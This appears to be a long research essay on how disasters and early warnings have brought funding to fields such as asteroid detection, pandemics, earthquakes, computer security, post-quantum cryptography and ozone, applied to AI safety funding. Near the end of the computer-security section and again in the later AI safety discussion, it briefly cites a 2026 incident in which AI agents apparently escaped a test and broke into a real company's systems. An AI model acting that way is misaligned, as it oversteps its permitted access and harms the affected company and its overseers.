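The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied which disasters have this effect. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his book *After Disaster* as finding that more damage and news coverage usually go with more attention to the underlying problem, but that the politics afterwards differ a lot between fields. Lecture slides on the book, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, compare congressional testimony on hurricanes and earthquakes. Testimony on hurricanes was always mainly about disaster relief. Testimony on earthquakes was too when the hearing concerned a particular earthquake, but otherwise it was mainly about the federal earthquake research programme. Unlike most people concerned with hurricanes, seismologists and engineers had something to ask for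 in years without a major disaster.

A disaster can also help people whose proposals are already waiting. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. But DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event is usually not enough to change policy, which changes as experience of similar events builds up. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that after a disaster some groups try to widen the discussion while others try to contain it.

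A law can make prevention funding depend on a disaster. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes a 1988 act that gave American states money to reduce future damage, but only after they had suffered a disaster. The amount was set at 10% of certain federal repair funds. From 1988 to mid-1996 this money came to less than 2% of general disaster relief. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised the amount from 10% to 15% of those repair funds but still required a disaster first.

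Programmes don't always survive. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from an earthquake in February 2001. The Bush administration ended it that year anyway, and members of Congress tried and failed to restore its $25 million. Birkland thinks it was easy to end because no law required it and few local people fought for it.

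### Asteroids

Asteroid researchers discovered their field's frightening event themselves. In March 1993, Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy, who were searching for comets and asteroids from Palomar Observatory in California, found a comet that had broken into pieces near Jupiter. Astronomers calculated that the pieces would hit the planet in July 1994, so telescopes all over the world were pointed at Jupiter when the impacts left dark scars as large as the Earth. If nobody had been looking for such objects, astronomers would probably still have noticed the scars, but nobody would have known the impacts were coming.

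According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), a House committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid more than a kilometre wide that crosses the Earth's orbit. The committee's report is dated 3 August 1994, less than two weeks after the last piece of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. The committee could act so quickly because a NASA workshop had worked out the same plan in 1992, in a study Congress requested after an asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989.

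Funding came more slowly and in much smaller amounts. NASA opened an office for the search for near-Earth objects in 1998, and the programme received only about $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009. This was still enough to do most of what the committee had asked, though a few years late. By 2014 NASA had found about 95% of the kilometre-wide objects.

In 2005 Congress set a harder target. NASA was to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but Congress specified no money for the work. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, gives the budget for each year:

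| Fiscal year | NASA spending on finding and deflecting asteroids | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Four years after Congress set the 140-metre target |
| 2011 | $7.8 million | The White House had asked for $20.8 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2013 | $20.5 million | A meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in February |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | NASA was planning to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
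| 2018 | $76 million | Includes $41 million for a test of deflecting an asteroid |
| 2019 | $157 million | Includes $98 million for the same test |

An 18-metre meteor exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. Dreier shows that the explosion almost certainly did not cause the doubling of NASA's planetary defence budget the next year, because the White House had finished its request for $40 million before the meteor arrived.

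Dreier thinks NASA got both funding increases because asteroid searches had become useful to its human spaceflight programme. Astronauts could not visit an asteroid until somebody had found a suitable one, and NASA made this argument when it requested the increases. Congress began paying for the deflection test before NASA had formally proposed it, probably because the Maryland laboratory that manages the test was finishing a solar probe and had no planetary missions lined up.

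NASA Office of Inspector General instead credits the growth up to 2014 to the target Congress set in 2005, while *NASA IG*, a news article on the 2014 audit, credits both the target and the plans for astronauts. The target gave NASA an official reason to ask for money, but it can't have been enough by itself, because spending hardly moved for five years after Congress set it. Asteroid researchers got most of their money by being useful to somebody with a more immediate goal, much like the safety researchers who recast their problems for present-day machine learning.

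The increase has lasted but is not secure. Spending reached about $200 million a year by 2024, though The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* calls the programme's hold on the money "tenuous". The next big project is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding the remaining 140-metre objects. It repeatedly lost to other proposals when it competed for money as a science mission, and moved forward only once planetary defence had its own budget line. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a shortage of funds then delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. David, a columnist for Space.com, reports that it may still launch as early as September 2027.

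By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, half the share Congress wanted found by 2020. One full-time civil servant oversaw the whole programme with help from one contractor. One person had also overseen it in 2014. Six in ten Americans say watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so public indifference can't explain the missed target or the small staff.

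### Pandemics

People in public health often describe the field's funding as a cycle of "panic and neglect". An outbreak brings emergency money, and governments let it run out after the outbreak ends.

Congressional attention to a new disease does not closely follow the number of people who are ill. DeLeo and colleagues compared worldwide cases of new diseases with mentions of those diseases in the *Congressional Record* for every quarter from 1995 to 2020. An extra eight human cases of bird flu were associated with about a third more entries. For COVID-19, an extra 1.7 million cases were associated with about 70% more entries by their reading, or roughly twice as many if the model's coefficients are converted in the usual way. Members of Congress were presumably reacting to experts' warnings that bird flu might begin to spread easily between people, not to the eight cases themselves. Such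 warnings are closer to argument than to visible harm.

The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and two senators in 2001 killed only five people but led to a large, lasting increase in research funding. The US Army had studied anthrax for decades, but civilian research was small. The National Institutes of Health spent roughly $50 million on research to counter biological weapons in 2001 and about $1.6 billion a few years later. Its budget for this work stayed near or above that level for the next decade. Some of the money would probably have come without the letters, because the attacks of 11 September had happened only weeks earlier.

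Funding for health departments was less durable than research funding. Federal preparedness grants to states and cities rose from under $100 million in 2001 to about $940 million in 2002. By 2020 they had fallen to about $675 million, roughly half their 2002 value after inflation. One likely reason is that research money had built laboratories and careers that universities had to defend every year, while health departments had little to show for preparing for emergencies that didn't come.

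The scare also shaped what scientists studied. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the number of grants for research on a few potential weapons, such as anthrax and plague, had risen from 33 to 497, while the number for more common germs had fallen. The institutes replied that most of the new money would not have gone to those other germs anyway. In either case, the government paid for work on the threat that had alarmed it. This should discourage anyone who hopes that an AI incident will bring money for abstract theory.

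Ebola funding followed the cycle more closely. The epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, and in December 2014, about nine months after Guinea confirmed its outbreak, Congress approved $5.4 billion. In 2016 the Obama administration moved more than $500 million of the remaining money to fight Zika, because Congress had not yet approved funds for that virus. By early 2018 American health officials were planning to cut their epidemic prevention work from 49 countries to 10 as the Ebola money ran out, though Congress later provided some more.

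Congress responded to COVID-19 quickly, passing an $8.3 billion law in March 2020, two days after it was introduced, and a $2 trillion law three weeks later. DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the 11 COVID laws Congress passed by that autumn tried to change policy to prevent a similar crisis, which is understandable in an emergency. But there had been time to think by September 2021, when the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for future pandemics, and Congress never funded anything close to that. Five deaths from anthrax had led to a larger proportional increase in long-term research budgets than COVID-19 did, though COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans.

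Biodefence funding may have won support from both parties because the anthrax letters were an attack, so the money could count as national security. By 2021, in contrast, Americans were divided over much of the response to COVID-19. An AI disaster could unite the parties or divide them, depending on whether people blamed a foreign government or an American company.

### Earthquakes

The San Fernando earthquake struck the edge of Los Angeles on 9 February 1971 and killed about 65 people, many of them in a hospital that collapsed. A dam above the San Fernando Valley also came close to failing, and officials evacuated about 80,000 people who lived below it.

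Earthquake engineering was already an established field. Seismologists had founded a professional society after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, and engineers had set up their own research institute in the late 1940s. Federal agencies and universities paid for most of the research, while practising engineers wrote model building codes, largely in their spare time.

Within about two years, California restricted building on top of active faults, raised the standards for new hospitals, and started a network of instruments to record strong shaking. The state pays for the network with a small fee on building permits. This funding is unusually durable because it continues as long as people build, even if they forget the earthquake.

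The federal government did not pass a law creating a national earthquake programme until October 1977. Birkland links the law to the Alaska earthquake of 1964 as well as San Fernando, which fits the idea that experience has to accumulate. In 1975 Chinese officials evacuated much of the city of Haicheng shortly before a large earthquake, and many seismologists came to believe they would soon be able to predict earthquakes. The law funded research on prediction as well as on reducing damage. Scientific optimism therefore helped attract some of the money, and it's hard to say how much fear contributed to the law.

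Federal agencies spent very roughly $20 million a year on earthquake research in the mid-1970s. A 1977 law allowed up to $55 million for research in 1978 and up to $80 million in 1980, divided between the Geological Survey and the National Science Foundation, though Congress could appropriate less. Congress lowered the ceiling to about $59 million for 1981, while prices were rising by about 10% a year.

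Congress renewed the programme repeatedly, and in 2004 used it as the model for a similar programme on windstorms. But knowing more has not always changed what people build. Birkland observes that outside California, few states planned for earthquakes and building codes usually ignored them. Earthquake prediction, which had helped win support for the programme, never worked.

### Computer security

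On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers across the internet. It destroyed no files, but he had misjudged how often it should copy itself, so it kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use. The usual estimate is that it hit about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, though that number is partly a guess.

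The American military had been paying for research on computer security since around 1970, and the National Security Agency had a centre for it, where Morris's father was chief scientist. But most of this research was about keeping secrets on computers that several people shared. It included mathematical models of who should be able to read what, which were not much use against a program designed only to spread.

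The people who stopped the worm were mostly programmers at universities. Groups at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed its code and sent out fixes within a day or two, but they had trouble reaching everyone because many sites had protected themselves by disconnecting from the network that carried them.

Later that month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, arranged for an institute at Carnegie Mellon University to run a permanent emergency response team, the first of its kind. DARPA already funded the institute, so it did not need a new law or a new organisation, which is probably why this cheap response was also the quickest of the four.

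CERT, as the team was called, published the number of incidents reported to it, but not a running record of its budget. The count was 6 in 1988, 132 in 1989, 2,340 in 1994 and 137,529 in 2003. Other countries and companies set up their own teams. Funding did not depend on people remembering the worm, because new attacks kept coming and businesses that lost money to them were willing to pay for protection.

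The worm soon led to funding for people to respond to computer emergencies, but not for much new research. Congress passed its first large law dedicated to computer security research in 2002, fourteen years after the worm and one year after the attacks of 11 September. The law authorised about $900 million over five years.

Of these events, the worm most resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Both spread through computer networks, did limited damage and alarmed experts more than the public, at least at first. If the resemblance holds, money for containing and investigating AI agents should come fairly soon, while money for understanding why they do such things could take many years. The comparison is limited because AI safety research already had rich patrons in 2026, while computer security in 1988 had mainly the Pentagon.

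### What the early researchers had ready

When the anthrax letters arrived, Paul Keim's laboratory at Northern Arizona University had recently developed a way to tell anthrax strains apart by their DNA, and the lab used it to identify the strain in the letters within days. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked in the same small field as an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefense laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove he sent the letters.

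Canadian government scientists and American colleagues showed in 2005 that an Ebola vaccine protected monkeys, but outbreaks were small and the patients poor, so no company had much reason to finish testing it. Testing was still unfinished when the West African epidemic began. A trial in Guinea in 2015 found that the vaccine worked very well. Researchers could run that trial only because others had done the slow work of developing the vaccine ten years earlier.

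In 1965, engineers in Los Angeles persuaded the city to require shaking recorders in tall new buildings. Six years later, the San Fernando earthquake set off more than 200 recorders in and around the city, and engineers got far more data from it than from any earlier earthquake. Without the recorders, researchers funded after the earthquake would have had much less data to work with, and nobody could have collected the measurements afterward.

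All of these groups had small budgets compared with those that came later. They also had something concrete to offer, such as a laboratory test, a vaccine, a set of measurements or, for asteroids, a plan that a committee could copy. The mathematical models of computer security are the closest example here to abstract safety research, and they had little bearing on the worm. This is only one case, and the models did influence how people later built secure systems, but it suggests that a theory developed before a disaster may address a different kind of disaster from the one that happens.

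### The disasters nobody remembers

These cases are well known partly because money followed them. Few people outside astronomy have heard of two near misses from 2019 and 2020. In July 2019 an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide passed well inside the Moon's orbit, and astronomers discovered it the same day. In June 2020 another passed inside the Moon's orbit, and they found it only afterward. According to the 2025 audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, if the second asteroid had hit Earth, it would have released the energy of 200 megatons of TNT and flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away. Even a actual impact did not bring quick funding for NASA's search office, which opened 90 years after an object from space flattened more than 770 square miles of Siberian forest in 1908.

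People have forgotten events in other fields too. In December 1987, eleven months before the Morris worm, a Christmas greeting that sent itself to everyone in the recipient's address files clogged IBM's internal network, but no national response team followed. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more, and neither led to a preparedness programme on the scale of the one that followed the anthrax letters.

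Suppose a field has had 20 alarming events, and only 4 of them brought in money. If historians write about only those 4, readers will conclude that alarming events reliably bring money, when the true rate is one in five. Funding can even be the reason an event is remembered. People in computer security still talk about the Morris worm partly because it led to the field's first response team.

Birkland's method in *After Disaster* is less open to this mistake, because he compares events that did different amounts of damage to see which of them got attention. Nobody has done the same for AI. A fair test would start from a list of AI incidents drawn up before anyone knew which of them had led to funding, and it would have to include those that newspapers dropped after a day.

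## Fields that were funded before the harm arrived

Some fields got funding or changed their practices before the danger they addressed had hurt anyone. Post-quantum cryptography is the best current example, because it defends against a quantum computer that could break widely used public-key encryption, and nobody is known to have built one.

### Codes for a machine that doesn't exist

When your browser connects to your bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that other people can listen to. They do this with mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, for example, works because anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result.

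In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can choose a starting number such as 7 and divide its powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat. Because the pattern has length 4, the next step is to raise 7 to half that power, which gives 49 and leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers just below and above 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. If a starting number doesn't work, one can try another. A large quantum computer could find the length of the pattern even for a 600-digit number, which would take an ordinary computer far too long.

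IBM researchers used a small quantum computer to factor 15 in 2001. White House budget director Vought (2026) wrote in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an order to American agencies, that a machine that could break the codes in everyday use is "not yet known to exist" but may arrive in the coming decade.

For about twenty years after Shor's result, small groups of cryptographers worked on codes that a quantum computer could not break, mostly as part of ordinary academic jobs. In December 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for such codes. It received 82 entries, and researchers spent the following years trying to break them. Two well-regarded entries failed in 2022. One researcher showed how to break the first in a weekend on a laptop, and two others broke the second in about an hour on a single processor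 core. NIST released its first three standards in August 2024 (NIST, 2024).

This research was abstract in that nobody could run the attack it was meant to stop. But much of it was testable, since a quantum computer can break any code that a laptop can. A young cryptographer could build a career on breaking other people's proposals, and reviewers could check whether those attacks worked.

### Stealing now and reading later

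A spy can copy encrypted data today, store it, and read it once a quantum computer is available. Cryptographers call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 25 years, needs 10 years to replace its encryption, and expects a code-breaking quantum computer in 20 years. A record it sends today will be readable five years too early. A record it sends in year 9, still under the old encryption, will be readable 14 years too early. To protect everything, the hospital would have had to finish replacing its encryption five years ago. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that there is a problem if the years of secrecy plus the years of replacement exceed the years until the machine arrives.

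So the threat is in the future, but the hospital is exposing records now and can list them. Digital signatures are different, because someone who forges a signature in 2040 can't use it to log in to a bank in 2026. This may be why Vought gives agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2031 to change their signatures. The remaining systems have until 2035.

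The order also deals with the worry that an early safeguard may turn out to be the wrong one. Vought tells agencies to build systems that let them easily swap one code for another. Agencies may also combine an old code with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

The White House's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) estimates that switching to quantum-resistant encryption will cost $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035, excluding national security systems. The budget office called the estimate highly uncertain. MeriTalk reports that a large part of the money would go on replacing equipment that can't run the new algorithms. Almost none of it would pay for inventing the algorithms, which was done earlier and cost little.

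Argument alone worked slowly, though. NIST opened its competition 22 years after Shor's paper. By then quantum computers had improved, and the National Security Agency had announced in 2015 that it planned to move to new codes. Signs that a code-breaking quantum computer was getting closer may have spurred work in cryptography, as AI agents that write software later spurred Coefficient Giving.

### A pause among biologists

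In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA that could enter *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object. Berg then put off that part of the experiment.

By 1973 other scientists had found an easy way to cut DNA from one organism and copy it inside another. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the risk. For riskier experiments, these included using weakened bacteria that could not survive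 outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for its grantees in 1976.

Recombinant DNA was not known to have harmed anyone when scientists paused research on it, so they were acting on a conjecture. Some safety research followed. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a weakened strain of *E. coli*, which took him much longer than he expected. Government scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1979.

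But Asilomar is better evidence that scientists will restrain themselves than that a field can attract money before any harm occurs. The pause delayed work at a few laboratories by some months, and most researchers in the United States depended on the same government funder. There was hardly any industry to object, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded the year after Asilomar. The scientists also had a selfish reason to write their own rules, because politicians might write stricter ones. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months anyway.

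The 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause had far more signatures than Paul Berg's 1974 letter asking scientists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, but no leading AI lab paused in response. By 2023 each of these labs had competitors and investors, which Berg's colleagues mostly lacked.

### The year 2000

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 in 1999 and get 39. In 2000 it would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. Depending on the program, a pension might stop or an order might vanish.

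The programmer Bob Bemer warned about the Year 2000 problem in print in 1971, but for two decades almost nobody paid to fix it. Most of the spending came after 1995. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion, including around $8.5 billion by the federal government. Estimates of worldwide spending ran to $300 billion or more.

That is far more than anyone has spent on AI safety, and companies spent it before any major failure, though small ones had already happened. By 1997 some shops' card readers were rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000, and a Michigan grocer sued its till supplier because the tills crashed when customers used such cards. A company could also see the larger problem by setting a test computer's clock forward.

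A bank that fixed the Y2K bug in its own software protected its own accounts, and it would have been liable if it had not. The work therefore avoided the free-rider problem that affects protection from a global catastrophe. Banks also could not delay the work, because the deadline could not be moved.

Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the Y2K repairs were the reason. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But some of the spending must have prevented real failures, since programmers found and fixed many faults.

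Fixing the year-2000 bug was also repair rather than research. The Quantum Insider's *White House Report* contrasts it with the move to post-quantum cryptography, which agencies will have to keep revising. AI safety research resembles the year-2000 work even less, because nobody has a list of faulty lines of code to correct.

### Ozone before the hole

Countries began restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators, years before the discovery of the ozone hole, which people often remember as the reason for the worldwide ban.

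In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom then goes through a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so even a small loss would matter.

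Before anyone had measured ozone loss caused by CFCs, American shoppers started avoiding spray cans, Oregon banned CFC sprays in 1975, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted them too. In 1975 Congress told NASA to study the upper atmosphere. Even before scientists proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, the US Department of Transportation had spent about $20 million studying whether a large fleet of supersonic airliners, which was never built, would damage the ozone layer.

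CFCs were easier to replace in sprays, where manufacturers could use other gases or a pump, than in refrigerators and air conditioners. In the early 1980s, as computer models predicted smaller ozone losses, interest faded and the chemical company DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising cooperation and research but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The negotiators all knew about the ozone hole but officially left it out of their discussions because scientists had not yet shown what caused it. In 1988, after measurements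 had tied the loss to chlorine, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production altogether.

Theory was therefore enough to get research money and a ban on the uses that were easiest to give up, but it probably would not have produced a full ban nearly as fast. If AI safety follows the same pattern, arguments can get research funded and simple precautions adopted, but restrictions that cost companies a lot will need measurable evidence.

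The measurement depended on routine ozone monitoring, which the British had funded at that station since the 1950s, long before anyone was worried about CFCs.

### Nuclear war and the donors who left

A visible danger is not enough to keep research funded. Research on preventing nuclear war has had trouble keeping its funding, even though the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945 and their effects are well understood.

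The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, began funding nuclear work in the early 1980s as tension grew between the United States and the Soviet Union. No nuclear weapon had been used in war for more than 35 years, so the foundation was responding to alarm rather than to recent harm. Benedict, Platz and Schlater write in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that board member Jerry Wiesner wanted to fund graduate students because they would ask established scholars "rude questions".

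Other donors were already starting to leave. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Some of this decline was reasonable, since the Cold War had ended. But Persbo and Seyle report that some funders also thought arms control had stalled, while others doubted that private money had done much to help end the Cold War peacefully.

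That doubt may have been unfair. Benedict (2004), who ran MacArthur's peace and security programme, credits about $2 million of private grants with helping to develop the idea behind a government programme that later spent nearly $8 billion dismantling and securing Soviet weapons. Her own foundation had helped to fund the work she was judging, so the ratio deserves some caution.

The field lost $10 million to $12 million of its roughly $40 million in annual funding when the W. Alton Jones Foundation left in 2000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived public interest in security, but Benedict explains that share prices had fallen and the remaining foundations could not make up the loss. The Nuclear Threat Initiative began in 2001 with about $50 million a year. It spent much of this on practical work such as removing enriched uranium from laboratories, leaving research and policy groups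 with less than they had hoped for.

MacArthur announced in July 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field. In 2015 it had set out to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* quotes the board's explanation that there was no longer "a line of sight" to that goal. The board did not claim that the danger had gone and acknowledged that the grants had done some good.

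Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimates private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. She expected a new funder, Longview Philanthropy, to replace roughly $10 million of MacArthur's share after it left the field. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave a lower estimate of about $30 million for total funding after MacArthur's exit. Yearly figures quoted in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. A few large multi-year grants can make such totals vary widely from year to year, but most of that fall came before MacArthur announced its exit, so the exit can't fully explain it.

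MacArthur made its last nuclear grants in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Benedict thought the war had made people more aware of nuclear weapons than they had been for 25 or 30 years. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, DW reports. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, estimates there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is less than a fifth of the number in the 1980s, though all nine nuclear states are modernising their arsenals.

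Public attention rose while the largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation, was leaving the field. MacArthur had spent about $100 million on the field from 2015 to 2020 and roughly $30 million more on an orderly exit. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten core organisations in the exit programme found some replacement money, but most still worried about whether they could continue. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave it, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

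In April 2025, a group of donors led by the Carnegie Corporation set up a two-year, $10.2 million fund to reduce nuclear dangers. Its first round drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The number of applications suggests that the field had plenty of people with ideas.

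Visible danger is therefore not enough to keep donors. MacArthur left because the work was slow to show results. Abstract AI safety research is also slow to show results, so it could lose donors for the same reason.

### What the early movers had

| Case | Fixed deadline | Agreed mechanism of harm | Institution with a duty to act | Cost of the remedy | Paying user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography | No, but governments set their own | Yes, from 1994 | Yes, NIST | Low for research, billions to install | Yes, anyone with long-lived secrets |
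| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | No | No, the danger was a conjecture | Yes, the National Institutes of Health | Low | No |
| Year-2000 bug | Yes | Yes | Yes, each owner for its own systems | Very high | Yes |
| Ozone, 1974–85 | No | Mostly, though industry disputed it | Partly, through national regulators | Low for sprays, higher for refrigeration | No |
| Nuclear war research | No | Yes | Partly, but the same governments own the weapons | Low for research | No |
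| AI safety, 2015 | No | No | No | Low for research, remedy unknown | Hardly any |
| AI safety, 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Low for research, high for limits on AI | Yes for applied work, no for theory |

Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since most are famous because somebody acted early. But the very large sums went to the year-2000 bug and to installing new codes, where the funders were protecting their own systems. Work on ozone and nuclear war benefited everybody, and support for it weakened whenever people lost interest or stopped seeing progress. A fixed deadline helped but wasn't necessary.

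In 2015 the only condition AI safety met was that the research was cheap. Experts' median guess for human-level AI was 2040, but nobody had to act by then. Many AI researchers thought Bostrom's account of the danger was wrong, no public body was responsible for the problem, and hardly anyone wanted to buy a solution. There was much less agreement about the danger of recombinant DNA than about ozone depletion, and it still led to action. But recombinant DNA researchers answered to a funder that could set rules, while AI safety had only a few donors.

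By 2026, AI safety research met more of the conditions that had helped other fields get funded before the harm arrived. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can leave a test and break into a real company's systems, but it did not settle whether more capable agents would endanger humanity. Britain and the United States have public bodies that test models, though the American one lacks the kind of duty NIST had in cryptography to deliver a remedy. Customers also pay for models that behave reliably.

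Theoretical AI safety research has gained much less. It still has no deadline, no customer, and nothing like the hospital's list of exposed records. Researchers also can't yet refute a theory about the goals of a far more capable system the way cryptographers break a proposed code.

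## What late money buys and whether it lasts

By 2026 AI safety research had far more money and people than it had ten years earlier. Someone who thinks abstract research is neglected could accept this but argue that almost all of the growth went to experiments on existing models. They could add that the new support will disappear when people stop worrying about AI, or when AI companies stop making people rich.

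Conference papers support the point about experiments. The 2,328 safety papers that three leading conferences have accepted since 2019 cover these topics:

| Topic | Papers | Share | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | Study what goes on inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | Train models to behave as people want |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | Help models withstand inputs designed to fool them |
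| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | Attack models to find harmful behaviour |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | Block harmful requests and answers |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | Supervise models on tasks that are hard to check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | Test whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | Watch running models for signs of trouble |
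| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | Study how AI systems affect each other |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | Study models that mislead people |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | Develop the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | Contain models that might work against their users |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | Make small models misbehave on purpose |
| Policy, strategy, biological risk and AI welfare | 39 | 1.7% | Various |

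The six largest topics contain 89% of the papers, and researchers mostly work on them with models they can already run.

Like Silva's count, these figures understate theory. They miss a 2015 paper on corrigibility (an AI system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off) because researchers at MIRI presented it at a workshop. They also miss work on decision theory that MIRI's Nate Soares published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. A purely mathematical paper about interpretability counts only as interpretability.

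Conference papers are a poor guide to funding. Control has only nine, yet Redwood Research, the group best known for it, recently got more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving. Theorists would have had to publish 630 agent foundations papers elsewhere to match interpretability's conference papers alone. They may well have written that many forum posts, but it wouldn't make sense to count those together with papers, because a post can take an afternoon and nobody has to review it.

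### MIRI changes course

MIRI had money for abstract research well before the alarm of 2023. In 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI over two years. In 2020, it recommended another $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave MIRI several million dollars' worth of it.

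In January 2024 MIRI announced that in 2023 it had shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication, though it kept some technical research going. Its leaders had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. They wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems much better. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that MIRI will organise a march on Washington if 100,000 people promise to come.

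MIRI turned away from theory because it lacked time, not donors. This is a problem for anyone who expects alarm about AI to get abstract research funded. If people become alarmed because AI is improving quickly, that improvement also leaves less time for slow work, so an organisation that gets new money may sensibly spend it on something faster.

MIRI is only one organisation, though, and an unusually pessimistic one. Other people responded to the same progress by paying for more theory.

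### Sixty projects

The best example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the previous year. Open Philanthropy's technical safety team gave $46 million in total, but that figure covers a broader category of work.

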